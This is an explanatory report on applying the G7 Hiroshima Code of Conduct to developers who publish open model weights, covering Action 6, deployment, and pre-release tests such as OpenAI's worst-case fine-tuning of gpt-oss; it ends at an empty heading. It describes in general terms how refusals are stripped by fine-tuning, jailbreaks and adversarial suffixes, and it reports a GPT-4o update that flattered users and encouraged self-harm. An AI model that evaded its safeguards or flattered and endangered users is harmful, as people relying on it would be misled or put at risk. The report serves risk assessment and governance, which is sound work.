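# How the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct applies to developers releasing open weights

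## What is the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and what does it mean to release open weights?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) is a voluntary list of eleven recommended actions for organisations that build the most capable AI models. The actions range from testing a model for dangerous abilities to marking the content it produces. The G7, a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), published the Code on 30 October 2023. The European Union also takes part in G7 meetings.

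Some developers who follow the Code keep their models on their own servers, while others release open weights, which means publishing the models as files that anyone can download. The Code does not mention open weights, so developers who want to release them have to work out what several of its eleven actions mean in their case.

### How the Code came about

Japan held the G7's rotating presidency in 2023 and hosted the summit in Hiroshima that May, about six months after ChatGPT became public. In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar material. Their suggested topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, and did not include the public release of models.

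The working group's talks became the Hiroshima AI Process. Ministers met in September, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also mentions an October meeting with outside parties in Kyoto. The Code followed at the end of October, together with a shorter set of Guiding Principles under the same eleven headings. The G7 (2023) *Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, issued the same day, called on developers to commit to applying the Code.

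On 1 December the ministers placed both texts in a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework. According to the G7 (2023) *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement*, it has four parts: a background study of generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Guiding Principles, the Code, and a set of joint projects. The ministers also widened the Guiding Principles to cover everyone who handles advanced AI, including users, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use. The Code kept its eleven actions and still addressed only developers. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched a Friends Group of countries that endorse the process. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, count 49 supporting countries and regions.

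All this took about seven months. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) explains that the drafters kept the text somewhat abstract so that parties with different outlooks could accept it. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, thought it an achievement that the text was as specific as it was. That seems fair, given that seven governments had to agree on it quickly. But abstract wording is hardest to apply for people whose situation the drafters did not spell out, including developers who release open weights.

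### What kind of instrument it is

The G7 offers the Code as "voluntary guidance", with no regulator to enforce it and no penalty for ignoring it. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. Those that do should follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", which is the core of the Code's risk-based approach. For example, a developer whose model might help someone make a weapon should do more than one whose model sorts customer emails. Each developer makes the initial judgement about its own model's risks.

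The G7 also calls the Code a "living document" that it will review and update as necessary. It presents the Code as guidance to follow while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules of their own. Each jurisdiction may implement the eleven actions in its own way, so developers in Tokyo and Paris can face quite different national rules.

The Code carries no penalties, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa class it as soft law, which can influence behaviour without being legally enforceable. Companies may treat it as a standard of good corporate governance, or follow it because they expect binding rules later. Parties to a private contract may refer to it, and it may even affect a court's decision about civil liability. These effects are indirect because they depend on a customer, a judge or a legislature choosing to use the text. The G7 itself relies on publicity. At its request, the OECD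 built a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the Code. Like the Code, the questionnaire is voluntary. In *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) count 31 reports submitted under its second version between June and September 2026.

The Code is also unclear about whom it addresses. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products), but sets no threshold of size, cost or ability. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suspect that the drafters wanted to leave room for the technology to change. Without a threshold, mid-tier developers, such as a firm that trains a modest model for one language, well behind the leaders, cannot tell from the text whether the Code is meant for them.

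### The eleven actions

In shortened form, the actions are these:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's development, including before and during its deployment.
2. After deployment, find and deal with vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly what the system can do, where it falls short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
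4. Share information responsibly and report incidents, working with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in strong security, covering premises, computer systems and threats from insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
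8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Take appropriate care over the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

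Each heading comes with explanatory text, some of it concrete. Under Action 1, for example, the G7 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves as risks to examine.

How a developer releases a model matters more for some of the Code's actions than for others. A company can fund safety research (Action 8) or join a standards committee (Action 10) in much the same way whether or not it lets people download its models. The release method matters more for Action 2, because that action covers the period after a model is released.

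### Weights, and two ways to offer a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. They start out close to random, and training repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts until the model produces useful output. The finished weights and the model's published design, which sets out how the weights fit together, are enough to run the model.

Model weights also take up less room than a newcomer might expect. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says on a help page that its published model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has 117 billion parameters (another word for weights) and should fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Such processors are specialised, but a small firm can rent one by the hour.

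Suppose now that a developer has finished a model and offers it to the public in two ways.

One way to offer a model is as a hosted service, with the weights kept on the developer's servers. Users send questions through a website or an app, and the model runs on those servers and returns answers. The developer can keep records of requests, screen them with additional filters, close the account of someone who abuses the service, quickly replace a faulty version of the model, or shut the service down.

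The other way is to put the weights on a public website, which is called open release. A model that the public can download this way has open weights. The user downloads the file and runs it on a computer of their choosing. The model is the same and will give much the same answer to the same question, but the developer's position is different.

The developer of an open-weight model generally cannot see how people use it. When people run the model on their own machines, their questions and answers stay there. OpenAI tells users of its downloadable models that it does not receive the data they send to models they host themselves, unless they choose to share it. It provides a web form for reporting content that breaks its policies, so it can still learn of misuse, but only if somebody reports it. Many people run open-weight models through another company that rents out computing power. That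 company may be able to observe use, but the developer generally still cannot.

The developer also cannot take the model back. It can remove the file from its own page, but existing copies still work and people can share them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI cannot add protections or revoke access if attackers use the released models to cause harm. If a developer releases a corrected version, it reaches only the people who download it.

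The developer also cannot stop others from changing the model. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for checking content against a written policy, by fine-tuning its earlier gpt-oss. When someone fine-tunes or otherwise alters weights that another party published, they create a derivative model, which they can publish for others to alter again. Most of this work is ordinary and useful. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes without letting the notes leave the building.

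The same technique can weaken or remove safeguards. Developers commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent, but this behavior is stored in the weights, which further training can change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models from the Centre for Future Generations, identifies two ways around safeguards: fine-tuning and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model's refusals fail. Jailbreaking also works on hosted models, but the developer of a hosted model may notice a jailbreak and can then block it for all users.

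Open release is common despite these concerns, and there are good reasons for it. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025 had open weights. Among the many benefits it lists, start-ups and universities get access to models they could not afford to train, outside experts can examine a model for flaws, and organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises. Several of these benefits come from the same loss of developer control that causes the concerns. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own premises can trust that its notes stay private because the developer cannot see them.

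### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights when the public can download its weights, the numbers set during training, even if the training data and code stay secret. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and its training data, or at least a detailed description of that data, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

Usage is looser than those two sentences suggest, and in May 2026 the G7's digital ministers tried to tidy it up. The G7 (2026) *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* sorts models into four tiers. The top two are forms of open source. Below them comes "Open Weights AI", in which the weights and the code for running them carry an open-source licence. The lowest tier is "Weights Available AI", in which the licence restricts use, for instance by ruling out some commercial purposes. When the analyst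 firm RedMonk applied these tiers to 40 downloadable models, in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, it put half in each of the lower two and none in the upper two. (It acknowledged that fully open models exist, but found the best-known ones too weak to compete with those in its sample.)

Many, including the OECD, use "open weights" for both of the lower tiers, and this wider sense is more helpful for questions about the Code. A restrictive licence may give the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks it, but it does not let the developer see what that person is doing, retrieve the file or undo fine-tuning.

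### What counts as deployment?

The Code repeatedly uses the terms "deployment" and "placement on the market" for the point before which a developer should test its model and after which it should watch for misuse. For a hosted model, that point is the day the service opens. The G7 does not say when it occurs for a model whose weights people can download.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a binding EU law, interprets "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the Union by any route, including downloads. It also says that someone else who fine-tunes the model takes on the legal role of provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Code has no counterpart to either rule, and because each jurisdiction may implement the Code in its own way, the European rules do not carry over to Japan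 or the United States. The G7 ministers' framework of December 2023 states that users of open-source advanced AI are "not exempt" from the relevant principles, but that statement does not address what the developer should do.

"Deployment" seems open to two readings. It may happen when the developer publishes the weights, in which case the period for monitoring and fixing the model begins just as the developer loses most of its means to do either. Or it may happen each time somebody installs the model, in which case a popular model has thousands of deployers, many of whom have never heard of the Code, and the original developer may have no contact with any of them. What should a developer who releases open weights do under the Code, and how much of that can it still do once the weights are public?

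## Does the Code restrict or discourage open release?

No action in the Code calls for developers to keep their weights private or explicitly permits them to publish, and the terms "open source" and "open weights" don't appear in it. The answer therefore depends on passages that the G7 wrote for other purposes, chiefly the security advice in Action 6 and a sentence in the introduction about unacceptable risks. These passages seem to discourage open release only when a model would be dangerous if misused.

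### What Action 6 asks for

The word "weights" occurs three times in the Code, always in the explanatory text of Action 6. It first appears in a list of things a developer might secure, along with algorithms, servers and datasets. The G7 then asks organisations to store and work with weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access. Finally, it asks for a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak, and gives the example of limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

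If Action 6's advice to store weights with limited access applied to all weights at all times, every open release would go against it, because anyone can download openly released weights.

Action 6 can be read in two ways. On the neutral reading, it is about theft and leaks, and the G7 leaves the decision to release weights to the developer. On the hosted-model reading, the drafters had in mind a company that keeps its model on its own servers, so a developer that releases its weights is not following their recommendations.

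### The case for the neutral reading

The wording of Action 6 fits the neutral reading better. A release is unsanctioned if somebody makes it without permission, and in the text only the organisation that holds the weights could give that permission. The G7 does not ask developers to seek a government's consent. When a company's management decides to publish a model, it has sanctioned the release, and downloading the file is then not unauthorised access.

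The word "unreleased" points the same way. The drafters would have had no reason to single out unreleased weights if they thought that all weights should stay unreleased. (The phrase "proprietary and unreleased" is slightly ambiguous, since it could mean weights that are both or could list two kinds of weights. But if it listed two kinds, a developer that published a model under a restrictive licence would have to limit access to a file it was already giving away. The phrase probably means weights that are both.)

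The G7 is very unlikely to have come up with these phrases independently. In July 2023, three months before the Code, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out voluntary commitments for American AI companies that used the same phrases. The companies would protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and store the weights securely to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release". In the same document, the administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

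One of the seven companies that made those commitments was Meta, which was already letting people download some of its most advanced models. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", with no details on how they should decide this. They considered this a notable omission from the announcement, but not a surprising one, because the companies differed so much on the question. Meta would presumably not have signed if the wording had ruled out open release. The commitments are indirect evidence about the Code, because the G7 could have borrowed the words but meant something different by them, though nothing in the Code's text suggests that it did.

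The G7 borrowed the White House's passage on secure storage but left out its limit to unreleased weights. The Code's version covers "the model weights of advanced AI systems", and the heading of Action 6 extends security "across the AI lifecycle". This could be read as a preference for closed models, but loose drafting seems the likelier explanation. Both stated purposes of the storage advice no longer apply once a developer has chosen to publish, and the Code calls for security that is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, issued on the same day, has a shorter version of Action 6 that gives general advice on securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets and does not mention release.

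On the neutral reading, Action 6 still applies to open-weight developers. A company that plans to publish a model in June should keep it from leaking in April, when testing is unfinished and the model may not yet be trained to refuse dangerous requests. The company should also prevent leaks of anything it never plans to publish, such as a larger model or an early version without safeguards.

### The case for the hosted-model reading

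The rest of the Code gives the hosted-model reading more support, as its drafters seem to have had in mind a company with a website, registered users and logs. The G7 asks organisations to monitor for misuse after deployment and act on what they find (Action 2). It also asks them to disclose privacy policies that cover "user prompts" and the system's outputs (Action 5), which a developer normally sees only if the model runs on its own servers. Finally, it asks for tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system (Action 7).

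Although the Code's requests seem to describe a company that runs its model as a service, the G7 did not recommend that every developer become one, and it qualified nearly all of these requests. Developers should monitor "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk" and mark content "where technically feasible". Action 7 also gives a small sign that the drafters had more than services in mind, because it says the mark should identify "the service or model" that made the content.

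However, a better argument for the hosted-model reading than what the drafters had in mind is that developers choose how to release their models. If a developer can foresee that publishing the weights will leave it unable to watch for misuse or repair a serious fault, it can hardly claim later that monitoring was not feasible.

This argument seems right, but its importance depends on the model, since the G7 ties monitoring to the level of risk. Losing monitoring matters little for a model that summarises documents. But if a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, monitoring is a large part of what makes it tolerable at all, and a developer that gives up monitoring should have a good reason. Action 2 therefore weighs against open release in proportion to the danger, which will be small for most models.

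### The sentence on substantial risks

The Code uses "should not" only once, in its introduction. There, the G7 says organisations should not build or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that, among other things, help terrorists, "promote criminal misuse", or create "substantial risks" to people's safety, security or human rights. It calls such conduct "not acceptable".

This sentence is the closest the Code comes to restricting open release. The words "in ways" matter because the same model can be acceptable as a hosted service but unacceptable as a download. Suppose a model is good at troubleshooting the production of a nerve agent. On the developer's servers, filters can block most such requests and staff can close suspicious accounts. Once the weights are public, a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, without anyone monitoring them. If the resulting risk is substantial, the sentence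 counts against the open release but not the hosted service.

It is unclear how many releases the sentence covers. The G7 does not say how large a risk must be to count as "substantial". It also does not tell developers whether to count all the harm that people might do with a model or only the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. The two can differ greatly. If ten similar models are already available for download, an eleventh may be misused a good deal and still add almost no risk. Action 1 uses a different standard, "unreasonable risks", which seems to let a developer weigh benefits against dangers.

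The two texts of October 2023 also differ on criminal misuse. Under the Guiding Principles, organisations should not deploy systems in a way that would "enable criminal misuse", while the Code uses "promote" instead of "enable". Very few developers promote crime, but any capable downloadable model enables some, because a fraudster can use it. The G7 gives no reason for the change, which may be an editing accident, but a developer that follows the Code can fairly rely on the milder verb. For terrorism, both texts use "facilitate", which a developer can do without meaning to.

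The Code discourages some open releases, not open release as such, and each developer has to judge whether its own release is one of those discouraged. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that developers alone decide whether to publish, with no shared standards to guide them. The Code does little to change that, because two careful developers could easily disagree about what counts as substantial.

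### Who develops "the most advanced" systems?

The G7 set no threshold for "the most advanced AI systems", but the White House had set one in its commitments three months earlier. Where those commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was out of scope. The other released models the White House named were Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2.

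If "most advanced" in the Code meant only the leading models, the Code would hardly apply to open weights. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports an OECD estimate that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at launch, so most of them would fall just short of the leaders.

That reading is probably too narrow, because the G7 invites universities and civil society groups to endorse the Code, and they rarely train a model that beats every other. It makes more sense to include general-purpose models that are close to the most advanced. This definition is vague, and the models it covers change over time. A model that was among the most advanced in October 2023 is far behind now. The G7 does not say whether a developer may stop applying the Code to a model that has fallen behind. This gap is awkward for open weights because people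 may go on using old copies for years.

Small national models mostly fall outside the Code's scope. A university might, for example, train a modest model to handle its country's language well. The model's overall ability would be far below that of the leading models, so on an ordinary reading it would not be one of the most advanced systems. It could be the best model in that language, but fluency adds little to the risks at the top of the G7's list, such as weapons and hacking. Fluency could matter a good deal for disinformation, which is also on the list. The university can still follow the Code, since the Code's actions are voluntary and make sense for smaller models too.

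"Most advanced" also leaves out some narrow but dangerous models. The OECD's August 2025 primer for policymakers, *AI openness*, cites 2022 work by Urbina and colleagues showing that people could repurpose specialised drug-industry tools to help design biochemical weapons. A developer could publish the weights of such a tool without falling under the Code, because the Code's scope depends on how advanced a system is, not on how much harm it could do.

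### Who is the developer of a derivative model?

A software firm might download a leading open-weight model, fine-tune it on legal documents and publish the result. The new model would be about as capable as the original, so it would count as an advanced system if the original did. It is less clear whether the firm would be its developer, because the G7 does not define "developer" and has no test like the European Union's, which is based on how much computing power the extra training used.

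In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* of December 2023, the ministers asked each party to apply the principles in ways that suit its role, and accepted that only developers can carry out some parts. Together with their remark that users of open-source models are not exempt, this brings the firm under the principles whatever one calls it. But the ministers only widened the range of parties covered and did not extend the principles to smaller models.

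The most sensible approach is probably to treat each party as the developer of what it changed. The firm chose the legal documents, so it should look after that data (Action 11). It can test whether the extra training weakened the model's refusals (Action 1) and describe what it altered (Action 3), but it cannot answer for how the original developer gathered its data. Testing the derivative also falls to the firm because the derivative did not exist when the original developer released the model. This division fits the ministers' statement that different actors "will have different responsibilities", although the ministers have not specified it.

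The approach fails where it would be most useful. Transformer reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed. The people who make these versions are unlikely to consult the Code, and some may be private individuals, whom it does not address because it is for organisations. Among those who follow the Code, that leaves only the original developer to take such versions into account before it publishes.

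### The eleven actions before and after release

The table sorts the actions by when a developer can carry out the main part of each.

| Action | When it applies | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate and reduce risks | Completed before release | The developer has to finish testing and build in its safeguards before copies spread |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | Needs control after release | The developer cannot see most use or force a fix onto existing copies |
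| 3. Report abilities and limits | Completed before release | Very little, as the developer can publish the document with the weights and update it later |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Partly needs control after release | The developer can share test results early, but hears of incidents only if others report them |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies | Completed before release | Policies on user prompts matter only if the developer also hosts the model |
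| 6. Invest in security | Protects weights until release | Protection lapses for the published weights and continues for everything else |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Needs control after release | Whoever runs the model may be able to switch the marking off |
| 8. Do safety research | Before release, and at any time after | Nothing |
| 9. Address the world's great challenges | Before release, and at any time after | Nothing |
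| 10. Support technical standards | Before release, and at any time after | Nothing |
| 11. Take care over data | Completed before release | The developer cannot withdraw personal data that the model has memorised |

Some of these placements are debatable. The part of Action 1 about reducing risks "throughout" deployment belongs with Action 2. Action 7 would move up the table if developers could train a watermark into the weights that nobody could remove. A watermark added by separate software is easier to remove because, as the OECD's primer points out, people who hold the weights can write their own software to run the model and leave out the developer's protections. The primer also supports the entry for Action 11, since it describes how attackers can use open weights to extract private details that a model memorised in training.

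### Has the G7 filled the gap since 2023?

Since 2023 the G7 has taken up the subject of open models, but mostly as a question of economics and vocabulary.

The fullest official discussion of the risks is the OECD's, in the primer. A working party discussed an outline of it in November 2023, just after the Code came out, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that works through the OECD, approved the final text in June 2025. It is not a G7 document, although the OECD thanks the delegations of five G7 countries for their contributions. (Japan and Italy are not on the list.)

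The primer gives developers some help in applying the Code. For example, it explains that people who built on an open model may not install a developer's fix because they lack the skill or want to keep a function that the update would remove. It also shows that one developer's release can cause problems for another. Researchers used the weights of open models to work out "adversarial suffixes", strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the request. The same strings worked on closed models. A release that its developer has fully sanctioned may therefore create the kind of vulnerability that other companies have to deal with under Action 2.

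The OECD recommends looking at marginal risks and benefits. It suggests that developers ask whether they could get the same benefits without publishing the weights, and whether they could reduce the risks without withholding them. It also warns against relying on marginal risk alone. If each developer compares its model with the last one published, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. That is a good reason to judge "substantial risks" by both the risk a release adds and the total risk that results. But the OECD names no level of risk at which a developer should hold back. Its conclusion that developers should "carefully weigh the decision to release model weights" is sound, but adds little to what the Code already implies.

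The OECD's next paper focused on the benefits of openness instead. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, requested the discussion paper to prepare for its digital ministers' meeting. *Benefits of AI openness* found that countries with more open-source AI activity tended to have higher economic growth, in a sample of 33, according to Digital Watch. The OECD measured that activity by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This correlation does not show that openness causes growth, as growing economies may simply employ more programmers. The bigger limitation for anyone applying the Code is that the OECD left risks and downsides to future research.

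The ministers approved their four-tier vocabulary for open models in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Open Source Initiative (2026), a non-profit that maintains a well-known definition of open source, helped draft the text over three months and took part in the negotiations. In all four categories, the developer releases the weights free of charge, along with the code needed to run them. The categories differ in the licence and in what else the developer publishes.

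| Category | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Published | Published in full |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Published | Published, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not needed | Not needed |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for instance by purpose or country | Not needed | Not needed |

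None of the categories has a safety condition. A developer can publish an untested model with no safeguards and no model card (the document that describes a model's abilities and limits), and still use the top label if it shares all the parts under the right licence. A safety restriction can even lower a model's category. The G7 defines an open-source licence as one that allows use without restrictions, so a model whose licence forbids weapons work drops from "Open Weights" to "Weights Available". This makes sense for a vocabulary about licences, which the ministers present as a "non-binding reference" on terminology, but it means readers can't use the labels to judge whether a release was wise.

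The ministers did add a general caution that people should assess openness in light of dual-use concerns (that a useful ability could also serve a harmful purpose), security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. They also called for future work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", including malicious use. This wording is odd, because making a model more open does not stop people from misusing it.

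In their declaration from the same meeting, the G7 ministers discuss open models under AI adoption and economic growth, where they mention "the management of possible risks" in passing. They discuss the Hiroshima AI Process separately, under secure AI, where they recognise that malicious actors may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They do not connect that danger with public weights. They praise the revised reporting framework (the questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code) but do not mention the Code itself or any plan to revise it. A developer still has to determine from its own tests whether its release would pose substantial risks.

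## What should a developer evaluate before publishing weights?

Before publishing weights, a developer should test its model and the models that other people could make from it. Under Action 1, the G7 asks for tests at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The developer's staff and independent outsiders should both take part, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

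The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, for example from a model that controls machinery
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values, such as disinformation
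- chain reactions that could affect a whole city

Open release matters more for some of these than for others. A biased model is about as biased on a laptop as on a server, but safeguards against weapons work and hacking are much weaker on a downloaded copy. The evidence on self-copying models is thinner. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, left out loss of control over AI because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.)

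### The last checkpoint

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later and could not roll back in the same way. People were downloading it more than three million times a month.

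Only tests done before release can change the developer's decision to publish. Later tests are still useful because the developer can use the results to try to persuade people to stop using a faulty model, but it cannot force them to.

A developer can add checkpoints by delaying publication, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report, based on Z.AI's own account, that vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then offered it more widely through its own servers and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A hosted trial shows how people use a model while its safeguards are working, but not what they would do without them.

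Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again whenever something important changes, including how the developer releases the model. If a company tested a model thoroughly for its hosted service but later decides to publish the weights, the earlier results are no longer enough.

### Testing the model as others could change it

Developers of open models have often estimated the risk of misuse by counting how many dangerous requests the finished model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff, points out that this measures only the version the developer released. On a test made up of long questions about making biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the approximate level of human experts. The first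 score showed only that the refusals worked, and did not measure the model's ability to answer the questions.

People can deliberately train a model to stop refusing harmful requests or to get better at a dangerous task. They can also weaken its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this effect. A developer should therefore test the model after ordinary fine-tuning as well as after malicious fine-tuning.

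A developer that is mainly worried about novices should still test its safeguards against experts, because one capable team can remove them and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Most people will never try to remove safeguards themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive.

The G7 does not mention modified models in Action 1, but its wording covers them fairly naturally. Tests should address risks "whether accidental or intentional". For weapons risks, developers should consider how their systems can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", who can modify an open model before using it.

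Researchers broadly agree that developers should test for malicious fine-tuning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Few developers seem to run these tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running them before release. They also found no standard procedure, so a developer that wants to follow Action 1 has to design much of the test itself.

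### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025 and focused its worst-case tests on the larger model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's internal rules. In biology, a model at that level would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

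Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training tools to make one version that almost never refused, one specialised in biology and one specialised in hacking. They released none of them. They made no worst-case version for AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks under its rules, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that fine-tuning would not change this.

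For comparison, they used OpenAI's o3, a leading hosted model of the time, which the company had already judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they removed o3's refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the worst-case version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that practitioners rarely write down) and below it on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra biology training.

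The one-point lead means little. The OpenAI model card, which covers the final version of the model rather than a near-final one, shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points.

The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. OpenAI also built simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack, and every model scored zero without help. The extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general failings, such as poor use of time, that specialised training did not fix.

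SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests, on which the worst-case version scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed OpenAI's method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test built from laboratory procedures not available online. It declined an urgent request to use stronger supporting software in all its tests, saying this would add little.

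OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this fine-tuning, and the company published the weights.

This is a good example of Action 1 in practice. The testers made a serious attempt to attack their own model and described the weaknesses of their method. They might not have reached the worst case, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The process could have been more independent, since OpenAI made the final judgement and the reviewers worked from an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. Still, the Code leaves the decision to the developer, and OpenAI gave outsiders enough access to change the tests.

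### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Nobody can measure it directly, so developers compare test scores, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It fine-tunes its unreleased model to do as well as possible, and the model gets 60 right. The table compares this score with four baselines (all the numbers are invented).

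| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a search engine | 30 | +30 | The release would help novices a great deal |
| The best open model, as published | 48 | +12 | The release would noticeably advance open models |
| The same open model after equal fine-tuning | 58 | +2 | An attacker would gain almost nothing |
| The best hosted model, without its refusals | 70 | −10 | The release would add nothing, if attackers can already use the hosted model this way |

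The same score of 60 can support publication or count against it, depending on the comparison. The third row usually best shows what the release would add, because an attacker can already download the older model and fine-tune it. The second row is unfair to the new model because it compares a modified model with an unmodified one. OpenAI's tests had this flaw, since Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival. They acknowledged underestimating the worst that the other open models could do, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

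The last row is the easiest to abuse, because the public mostly can't use a hosted model without its refusals, even though its developer can. Attackers may get some of the same answers by jailbreaking the service, but perhaps only until the developer notices. A hosted model is a fair baseline only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it.

The first row instead comes closer to measuring absolute risk, meaning all the harm that people could do with the model, whatever else is available.

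The case for publishing also depends on when the developer compares its model with others. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI found that they matched the worst-case version of gpt-oss closely enough that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models strengthened the case for publishing within a few weeks, although gpt-oss had not become any safer.

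### How far behind are open models?

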